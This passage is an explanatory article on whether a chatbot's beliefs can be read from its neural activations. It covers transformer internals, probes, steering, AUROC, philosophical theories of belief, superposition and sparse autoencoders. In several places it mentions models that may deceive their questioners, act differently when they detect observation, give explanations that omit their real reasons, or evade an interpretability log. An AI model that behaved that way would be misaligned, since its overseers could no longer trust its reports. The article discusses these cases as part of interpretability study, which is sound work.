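# Can the beliefs of a chatbot be read from its neural activations?

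## What is inside a chatbot, and what "black box" means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Everything the model computes between the question and the answer is a number, and whoever runs the model can save every one. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent. Some hope to learn what a model takes to be true, including things that its answers leave out or contradict.

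Asking a chatbot what it believes is least reliable when it may be deceptive, which is also when the answer matters most. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared testing a model for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is perhaps not useless but very unreliable. He made the comparison in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* describes a milder failure, from a 2023 experiment in which Sam Bowman and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. On the next question the models usually picked A again, right or wrong, and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. It is disputed whether reading the numbers inside a model works better, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what those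 numbers are.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most chatbots use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in the order in which text passes through them. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This example treats each of the six words as one token. For each token, the program looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, in a table learned during training. At this stage, "Jordan" gets the same vector it would get in a sentence about the River Jordan.

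The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so at "Jordan" it can bring in the information that the previous word was "Michael". The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view of it as a kind of lookup, in which some of its numbers detect a pattern in the incoming vector and others determine what to add to it when the pattern is there.

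Neither part replaces the vector that came in. Each adds its result:

vector after the layer = vector before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward part adds

The running total at each token is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) think of it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and all the layers pass their results through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further and calls the stream the only channel between components at different layers and positions. This role makes it a natural place to take readings.

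Models vary widely in size. GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, has 96 layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a smaller model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream at each token. Saving the stream after every layer of that model produces nearly 800,000 numbers for the six-word sentence alone.

At the end, the model turns a vector back into a word. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, while at the last layer a single multiplication extracts the prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector for this purpose, and the model multiplies the final vector at "of" with each of them to get a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities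 that add up to one. If training has gone well, "basketball" gets one of the highest probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole procedure again for the next one.

Training produces the weights, which are the numbers in the lookup table and the multipliers inside each layer. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation, also called a hidden state, is a list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text, and it is different for every text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) connects this difference to an old distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they sleep. In a neural network, a standing belief like that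 would be in the weights, and a current judgment would be in the activations. Reading activations can therefore reveal, at best, what the current text has called up.

### Directions, interventions and a score for detectors

There is no reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream to have its own meaning, such as sport for number 17 and France for number 18. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, mixing all the numbers with one another, and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. (This argument fails for neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward parts, so single neurons are more likely to mean something.) Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a line in the space of activations, and how far an activation lies along it may represent some property, such as "this statement is true".

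Researchers can measure an activation against a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the direction for "true" were (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 1) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. An activation of (1, −2) would score 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which puts it on the "false" side. The calculation is the same for real activations, but the lists are longer. The model does the same calculation in its last step, where it scores each word by taking the dot product of the final vector with that word's own vector, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes.

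Because all layers share one stream, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction as applying to every layer, even when researchers found it at only one. This assumption is only partly safe. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the coding shifts between layers, and that an older method that ignores the shift produces gibberish in the early layers.

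A high score along a direction shows a correlation. To test whether the model uses that direction, researchers make an intervention: they change an activation on purpose and watch the output. In the two-number example, adding twice the direction to (1, −2) gives (2.2, −0.4), whose score is now +1. If the model then begins to treat the false statement as true, the direction affects its behavior. Adding a direction in this way is called steering. Amodei recalls a well-known case in which Anthropic amplified a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

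Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a model into another. Scientific American describes an example from the work of David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. Bau's group runs a model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and saves the activations. They then run it on "blah blah blah plays the sport of", and the model outputs something other than "basketball". They copy saved activations into this second run, a few at a time, until "basketball" comes back. The activations that restore the answer are in places that matter for it, but other places may matter too. Peter Hase, a researcher at Anthropic, has found that editing layers this method does not pick out can also change a model's answer.

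Studies that try to detect something in activations, such as a lie, usually report AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of true statements gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking. If every statement on a new topic scores above a cut-off chosen on an old topic, the detector will label them all true, even if it ranks them perfectly.

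### Three meanings of "black box"

A black box is ordinarily a device whose inputs and outputs are observable but whose inside is not. People who call chatbots black boxes make at least three different claims, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

Calling a chatbot a black box can mean that people have no access to its internal state. A customer who sends text to a company's server sees only the text that comes back. James Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, agrees that a language model is a black box to such a customer, but he calls this a limit of access, since anyone who has the weights can read the internal state layer by layer. Bau's complaint that companies such as OpenAI keep their largest models secret is also about access (OpenAI gives safety as the reason). Even some basic facts are secret. Chalmers can say only that the residual stream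 of Claude 3 Sonnet has over 10,000 numbers per token, because the exact figure is proprietary. The black-box claim is false for models whose weights anyone can download, but it holds for outsiders to a closed model, who therefore depend on the company that sells it for most of the evidence about its inside.

Laboratories themselves say that they do not understand their models. Amodei writes that people outside the field are often surprised to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". The front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, has the line "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic has all the weights and activations of its models, so both statements are about a lack of understanding rather than a lack of access. Bau, who spent twenty years as a software engineer, contrasts this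 with ordinary programs. If a website drops in Google's rankings, someone at Google will have a good idea why, but for current AI "there is no such understanding" even among the builders. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters, which mostly mean nothing on their own, in a language whose spelling nobody has worked out.

Understanding comes in degrees, and something can be incompletely understood without being a black box. Henry describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups of experts fully understand how modern AIs work, then answered that none do, because "AIs are black boxes". Henry agrees that none do but rejects the reason. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, yet nobody calls the worm a black box.

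Researchers disagree about how much they understand of language models. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread its early evidence of superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. Cammarata and Hilton may be estimating different things, because researchers can know what most single neurons respond to and still know very little about what the neurons compute together.

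The remaining claim is that nobody can put the model's workings into the form "the model takes it that such-and-such is the case", and this could remain true even after a large advance on that front. The reason, according to Chalmers, is that much of interpretability finds concepts, and a list of active concepts does not amount to a thought. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the complete sentence is not enough, because a system can represent that a war has broken out as something that has happened, something to bring about, or a supposition. Chalmers would like a running log of a system's goals and judgments, with entries such as "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win", but he wrote that there were no broad and reliable techniques for this as of early 2025. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*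 (2026) describes the same difficulty with activations, stating that "we can't easily decode them to read Claude's thoughts". It presents a tool that writes sentences about activations, and warns that the sentences can be wrong.

This last claim matters most for the question of belief. Reading a model's beliefs from its activations requires access to its internals. Understanding the mechanism helps, but a researcher could understand much of it and still not know what the model takes to be true.

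### Brains are harder to get into

Some AI experts dismiss the black box problem because people are black boxes too, and we depend on them all day without being able to tell what they are thinking (Fortune, 2025). Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, calls human minds, animal minds and language models black boxes, and concludes that psychology is well equipped to study all three.

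Researchers have much better access to an artificial network than to a brain, and Bau speaks of "experiments that neuroscientists would only dream of". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons, and loses access to them when the probe is removed or the volunteer goes home. Someone who studies an artificial network can record every neuron on millions of inputs and return to the same, unchanged neurons a year later. They can also look up the strength of each connection, which even a full map of a brain's connections would not show. Switching neurons on and off is trivial in a network, whereas a technique for doing this in brains was a major advance for neuroscience.

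Yet people manage to deal with one another, mostly by inferring beliefs and desires from what others say and do. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined having every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, because nobody has such facts about anyone. Chalmers observes that for AI systems it nearly is one, since researchers can have almost all the computational facts. They lack a method for getting from those facts to the beliefs, and the habits people use to interpret one another may mislead them, because an AI system's psychology could be quite unlike a human's.

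### Information present, information used, content believed

Suppose a woman at an office has an unopened email saying that the two o'clock meeting has moved to three. The information is present, since anybody who looked through her inbox could learn the new time, but it has no effect on her. She then reads the email, decides that the sender has mixed up two meetings, and answers a colleague's question with "the email says three". She has now used the information, and a different email would have changed her answer, but she still goes to the meeting at two. She believes the information only if she takes the meeting to be at three. That belief would affect many things she does: she would have a later lunch, tell a visitor to wait, and be puzzled to find people in the room at half past two.

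Findings about language models can be sorted into the same three steps. Information is present in an activation if someone can recover it from there, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Its presence is easy to show but does not prove much, because a rich enough list of numbers correlates with many things. Researchers can show that the model uses the information by changing that part of the activation and checking that the output changes accordingly. Chalmers notes that many philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content rest on one or both of these ideas, namely what the state carries information about and what it goes on to do.

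Even if a model carries a claim and uses it, it may not believe it. A model writing dialogue for a flat-earther has to carry and use the claim that the earth is flat, or the dialogue would come out wrong. The same is true of a claim it is quoting or supposing. The woman who wrote "the email says three" was also quoting a claim, and her colleague could not have told from the message alone which time she believed.

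## What would make an internal state a belief

The woman at the office could also have hoped or supposed that the meeting was at three without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness. If the meeting is at two, a belief that it is at three is mistaken, while a hope or a supposition is not. So even if a language model represents the world, it doesn't follow that it believes anything.

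Philosophers describe belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it will rain today", and an attitude is a stance toward it. One person may believe that it will rain, and another may want it to. A third may have a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.25, meaning that she thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover both the proposition and the attitude from what goes on inside an AI system "propositional interpretability".

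The idea comes from "radical interpretation", which the philosopher Donald Davidson named in 1973. Davidson's interpreter must work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. In his example of Karl, Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact. Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a system, such as its weights, activations, inputs and history, and adds facts about its surroundings where they matter. His thought log would record the resulting interpretation as the system runs.

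Chalmers concedes that a complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also holds endless trivial beliefs, such as that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. The log would have to be limited to active judgments or to the entries that matter most. He also concedes that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade it, and that nobody has a complete theory of what gives a mental state its content. Theories based on information explain content by what a state correlates with. They work well for perception (a neuron that fires at edges represents edges) but less well for concepts like addition or democracy. Theories based on use explain content by what a state goes on to do. They handle abstract concepts better but often don't settle which of several contents a state has. Chalmers thinks that partial theories, for some systems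 or some attitudes, are a realistic aim.

### Four conditions on a state inside the model

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one such scheme, the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7, but only 75 cents from announcing 0.5 and 70 cents from announcing 1, so forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can see and change everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a state that marks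 a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four conditions for counting such a state as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy.* The state should mostly be right about matters the model ought to know and researchers can check. A state that gives much the same reading for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" fails. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since whoever controls the training data could mislead a model into believing falsehoods, but they found reasonableness much harder to test. Their condition still allows for false beliefs, which are often the interesting ones, because it applies only to a set of well-settled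 facts. Once a method has proved accurate on those facts, a reading of "true" for a false claim becomes informative.

To count as a belief, a state should give coherent readings. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading, so a state fails if it reads as true for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and false for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability, so a state also fails if it gives 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.6 for "Paris is not in France". Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

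*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A state that tracks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails this condition, and so does one whose direction flips from one subject to another. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they had learned about cities to read its beliefs about medicine.

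For an internal state to be a belief, the model has to use it, meaning that the state guides the output in the way a belief would. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the state. If it keeps recommending the umbrella no matter how hard they push, that is evidence that it wasn't using the state. Use is difficult to test more broadly because a belief's effect on what a speaker says depends on the speaker's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two will say different things.

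A state can meet some of these conditions without being a belief. On a list of settled facts, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and believed by most Westerners" and with "true and easy to verify online", and readings of these properties can also be roughly coherent. Classifiers that looked accurate have failed on sentences containing the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no condition is enough by itself, and they leave open whether any model has a state that meets all four.

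### Representing the world and acting in it

A state could pass all of these tests in a system that has no aims and does nothing that counts as action. Whether such a system believes anything is a further question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat this question separately from the question of representation. They take five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them.

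Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, so the activations carry information about the board. But a probe might in principle find only a record of the moves there, and learn the rules during its own training well enough to work out the board from that record. The researchers therefore edited the part of the activation that stood for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which satisfies the condition that the state must have effects.

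Another condition is that the system should reason with its representations in recognizable ways. Othello-GPT could predict moves even for boards that no legal game can reach, which suggests it relied on something more general than a memory of past games. Representations should also mirror the structure of what they represent, and for this condition Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment on color with GPT-3. After the model, which had learned from text alone, saw examples that paired shades of red with their numerical color codes, it could also match codes to blues, so it seems to have already represented the relations between colors. The remaining condition concerns how a representation came about. On one theory, a state in a toad's visual system represents small, dark, moving objects because evolution kept it for helping toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that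 reduce a model's errors.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that language models cannot represent anything. It is weaker evidence about any particular chatbot, because the findings come from different systems and Goldstein and Levinstein do not show that a single state in one chatbot meets all five conditions. They also report less favorable results, including evidence that Othello-GPT chooses moves partly by thousands of narrow rules of thumb. They accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

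The requirement that beliefs guide action is harder for a chatbot to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a system whose behavior serves no goal has neither beliefs nor desires. Producing mostly text doesn't seriously count against a chatbot, since a person who lived entirely through text messages could still have beliefs. Coding agents, which are models that write and test software over many steps, look even more like believers because they make plans, follow them and revise them when a test fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has also argued that training gives models shallow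 habits that shift with the prompt.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If slightly rewording a question changes the answer, it is hard to see the answers as steps toward one goal. Chalmers is less troubled. He observes that people also get many things wrong, and that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. When a model's answer changes with the wording, he compares its state to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither quite believes something nor quite fails to believe it. On this approach, a model could have firm beliefs about geography and none about free will. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust representations, but leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act.

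### When good prediction is enough

Some philosophers think we can tell whether a system has beliefs without looking inside it. According to interpretationism, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to explain its behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that beliefs explain what people do but add nothing to an explanation of why an apple falls. Language models seem to be like people in at least one respect. They sometimes make up a name and use it to refer to something new, and Lederman and Mahowald find this easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by details of the implementation. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should also give some to the claim that models have beliefs, though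 they don't claim to have proved interpretationism.

If interpretationism is right, reading activations has a smaller role. It could help predict what a model will do in an untested situation, but it could not reveal a belief that made no difference to any possible behavior. Many researchers would be content with that, because they want to know how a deceptive model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. That is also a fact about behavior, though a hard one to observe.

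In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers borrows the interpretationist's definition of belief without adopting the theory. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can suitably interpret its behavior as that of something that holds the belief. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. Programmers can then discuss whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them.

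Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the "quasi-" label applies too easily. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned users' remarks into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs and desires. Chalmers would probably accept the low threshold, since he is willing to ascribe goals and representations of a sort even to a thermostat. But with a threshold this low, learning that a system has quasi-beliefs tells us little about its mechanism. ELIZA and a large model could both qualify, and we would have to look inside them to see how different they are.

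In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wants people to use "knows", "believes" and "thinks" sparingly, because these words encourage them to see language models as more human than they are. He also advises repeatedly stepping back to recall how the systems work. He argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Natural selection favored reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Likewise, predicting the next word of a physics textbook may be easier for a system that represents some physics.

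Shanahan also ties belief to the ability to update on evidence from the world. A chatbot might seem unable to do this, since its weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar argument by pointing to learning within a conversation, where new text changes the activations and the later answers. Their answer is a better defense of current judgments than of standing beliefs, which return unchanged when the next conversation begins. The reply to the point about prediction is sound, but it shows only that a predictor could have beliefs.

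### Believing and merely accepting

Philosophers, following Michael Bratman, distinguish accepting a claim from believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial, reasoning from it and keeping her other statements consistent with it, but not rely on it outside the trial. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use this distinction to argue against listing what beliefs do and then searching a network for a state that does the same. An accepted claim can also cohere with others, appear across subjects and guide the output, so many states would meet the criteria for both belief and acceptance. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A classifier trained to separate true sentences from false ones cannot detect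 that difference.

Friedman and Duede want research to start from behavior in many settings. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues about weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish's nervous system handles electrical signals by applying signals to the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed them that prey produce narrow, local signals, while broad signals come mostly from communication between fish. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, the natural setting is a conversation, and researchers can vary its prompts, its length and the tools the model has. Such work has already found that models' stated opinions and related actions shift as a conversation grows longer.

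This is a fair objection to any study that trains and tests a probe in a single setting. But researchers could read the same state while they raise the stakes or change the evidence, and see whether it behaves like the lawyer's working assumption or like her private opinion. The objection therefore doesn't show that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs. Friedman and Duede are right that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, but that is a reason to do it. They also allow that work on mechanisms may produce important results, though not most of the explanation.

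Behavioral evidence also has a weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a model's unstable answers come from a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, so that it says one thing and believes another. It would be hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model was doing this or had no settled belief. Behavioral and internal evidence are therefore most useful together. Varied behavior can suggest what an internal state might be, and intervening on that state can test the suggestion.

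### Whose labels?

A probe can only sort a model's activations into the categories chosen as its labels. In the Othello research, simple classifiers did badly when the labels were "black" and "white", and well when they were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The two sets of labels differ because the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Friedman and Duede take the case as a warning that researchers project their own concepts onto the model. It is also mildly encouraging, because researchers could discover from the classifiers' results that they had started with the worse labels. But the comparison only ranks the labels that somebody has thought of trying.

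The rival labels are harder to separate in the case of truth. Researchers can use common misconceptions to distinguish "true" from "widely believed", because misconceptions are widely believed but false. Distinguishing "true" from "accepted by experts" is much harder, because researchers normally rely on experts to label statements as true or false. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they break an activation into features without using any labels. But someone must still interpret each feature, and Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable that Claude itself did this in Anthropic's best-known study.

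*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a more radical worry that goes back to Davidson and W. V. Quine. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system equally well. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. A model that gives a wrong answer may be honestly mistaken, or it may know better and want to mislead. If nothing settles which interpretation is correct, there is no unique thought log to recover, and the log will depend on the interpreter's prior choices. This problem is most serious for theories that attribute beliefs on the basis of behavior alone. If internal states also count, a researcher can check whether the man with the umbrella has a representation of rain or of sun. Some ambiguity may remain even then, as Chalmers concedes for theories based on use.

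The surroundings may matter as well. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. According to Putnam, somebody there whose inner states matched those of a person on Earth would have thoughts about that liquid instead of water. If he is right, activations alone do not determine what a state is about. Chalmers suggests writing "the clear liquid around here" in the log where the chemistry is unknown, which loses little for most practical purposes.

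### The model or the character

A chatbot's beliefs could belong to at least two things, the model or a character it produces. When a chatbot writes as a flat-earther, the character believes the earth is flat, but the model may not. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to what he calls virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Goldstein and Levinstein give a similar answer to the problem that a chatbot's beliefs and desires seem to change between conversations. If one instance writes poems on Monday and another plays chess on Tuesday, with the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, we can treat them as two agents with different beliefs and desires.

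This explains why a model can contradict itself between conversations, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch a model lying. If every conversation creates a separate believer, a chatbot told to act as a flat-earther might sincerely believe what it says. Alternatively, something might stay constant across roles, with activations representing both "the earth is round" and "this character says it is flat". Researchers can't settle this for a given model through philosophy, but they can ask the model to play a role and check whether an internal measure of truth changes with the role or continues to match the facts. The result would still depend on which activations they chose to measure, since some have to represent the character's view.

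Friedman and Duede mention theories on which a person's mind is fragmented, with different beliefs available in different situations. A model might be similar, with neither a single underlying set of beliefs nor an entirely new set in each conversation. A reading taken in one setting would then be correct for that setting but a poor guide to the model's beliefs in others.

### Sentences and maps

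All of this assumes that each belief corresponds to a sentence, but some representations aren't divided that way. A mouse, for example, has something like a map of the places it knows, which can be wrong even though it isn't a list of sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on the Llama 2 models, in which simple probes recovered the positions of cities and landmarks from activations. A map can represent that Lyon is south of Paris, along with many other facts, without a separate entry for each or a label marking them as true. A model could therefore lack the internal mark of truth that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for and still answer questions using a map that puts Lyon in the wrong place.

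Chalmers covers such cases with the term "generalized propositional attitudes", which include any state that represents the world as being a certain way. He grants that "belief" and "desire" may be crude terms from everyday psychology, as Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued, and that researchers may need to develop better ones. But he doubts that anyone will manage without some notion of goals and models of the world. For practical purposes, a map is often good enough. If a model's internal map has Lyon in the south and the model tells a user that it is in the north, researchers can investigate the discrepancy whatever they call the state. Thousands of narrow rules of thumb would be harder to work with, because they might produce the right answers without any single state that represents the fact.

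### What each view would accept as evidence

Philosophers with different views of belief disagree about which experiments are relevant to it. For each view, the table lists what would count as evidence for a belief and what would not be enough.

| View | Evidence in favor | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional interpretability (Chalmers) | A state that carries information about a proposition and plays the part of a judgment, rather than a goal or supposition | A list of active concepts |
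| Four conditions (Herrmann and Levinstein) | An internal mark of truth that is accurate, coherent, uniform and used, each to a high degree | High accuracy on one set of facts |
| Representation plus action (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Robust representations, together with stable dispositions to act toward goals | Representations without such dispositions |
| Interpretationism (Lederman and Mahowald apply it to language models) | Behavior that beliefs and desires explain well | An internal reading that makes no difference to behavior |
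| Quasi-belief (Chalmers) | Behavior that one can suitably interpret as a believer's | Behavior too inconsistent to interpret; the question of real belief stays open |
| Behavior first (Friedman and Duede) | Behavior across varied contexts, evidence and stakes, with internal methods in support | A classifier trained and tested in one setting |
| Caution about the word (Shanahan) | A system that updates in the light of evidence from the world | Fluent and correct answers |

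## Evidence from taking the network apart

For years, researchers had trouble getting even a list of active concepts out of a language model. Neurons were the obvious place to look, since each one is a single number that rises for some texts and not for others. But when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures and now argues that most neurons are understandable after all. Between the 2023 results and that argument, much of the field gave up on neurons and built other tools for taking networks apart.

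### Three concepts in two numbers

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, which is called polysemanticity. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Under this explanation, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

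Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the network has to represent three concepts: cat, car and bridge. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is about −0.5. If a text mentions only a cat, the activation is (1, 0), which scores 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. The two negative scores are called interference, and they do no harm here because the network can treat anything below zero as "absent". If the text mentions a cat and a car, the network adds the two directions and gets (0.5, 0.87), so cat and car score only 0.5 each instead of 1. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is the same activation as when none of them is present.

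So the scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each one appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more will appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. Activations made up of more numbers also have room for more concepts. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers typically have a dot product of around 0.016, so a network could represent far more than 4,096 concepts without any pair interfering much. But the small errors add up, typically to about 0.16 when 100 other concepts are active.

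If the two numbers are neurons, the first responds to all three concepts, while the second goes up for cars and down for bridges. Anyone who studied them one at a time would find both confusing. But neurons can also look mixed in a network with enough space for its concepts. Two concepts with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) do not interfere, but each neuron still responds to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition.

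### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need a way to recover the three concepts from the two numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to do this on a large collection of saved activations. It has many more features than the activation has numbers, and each feature has a reading direction and a writing direction. The autoencoder first gives every feature a score, using a formula that nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, also gives for a related tool:

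score = max(0, activation · reading direction + offset)

It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's writing direction by its score and adding up the results, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the scores)

The first term gets smaller as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that favors short explanations. (The writing directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions.) With λ = 0.1, scores of 1 for cat, 1 for car and 0 for bridge rebuild the cat-and-car activation exactly, at a loss of 0.2. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 also rebuild it exactly, because equal amounts of all three cancel, but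 the loss is 0.5. The penalty therefore moves training toward the correct scores, but it also biases them downward. For an activation with only a cat in it, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.95 instead of 1, so the rebuilt activation is slightly too weak.

Training does not label the features, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common.

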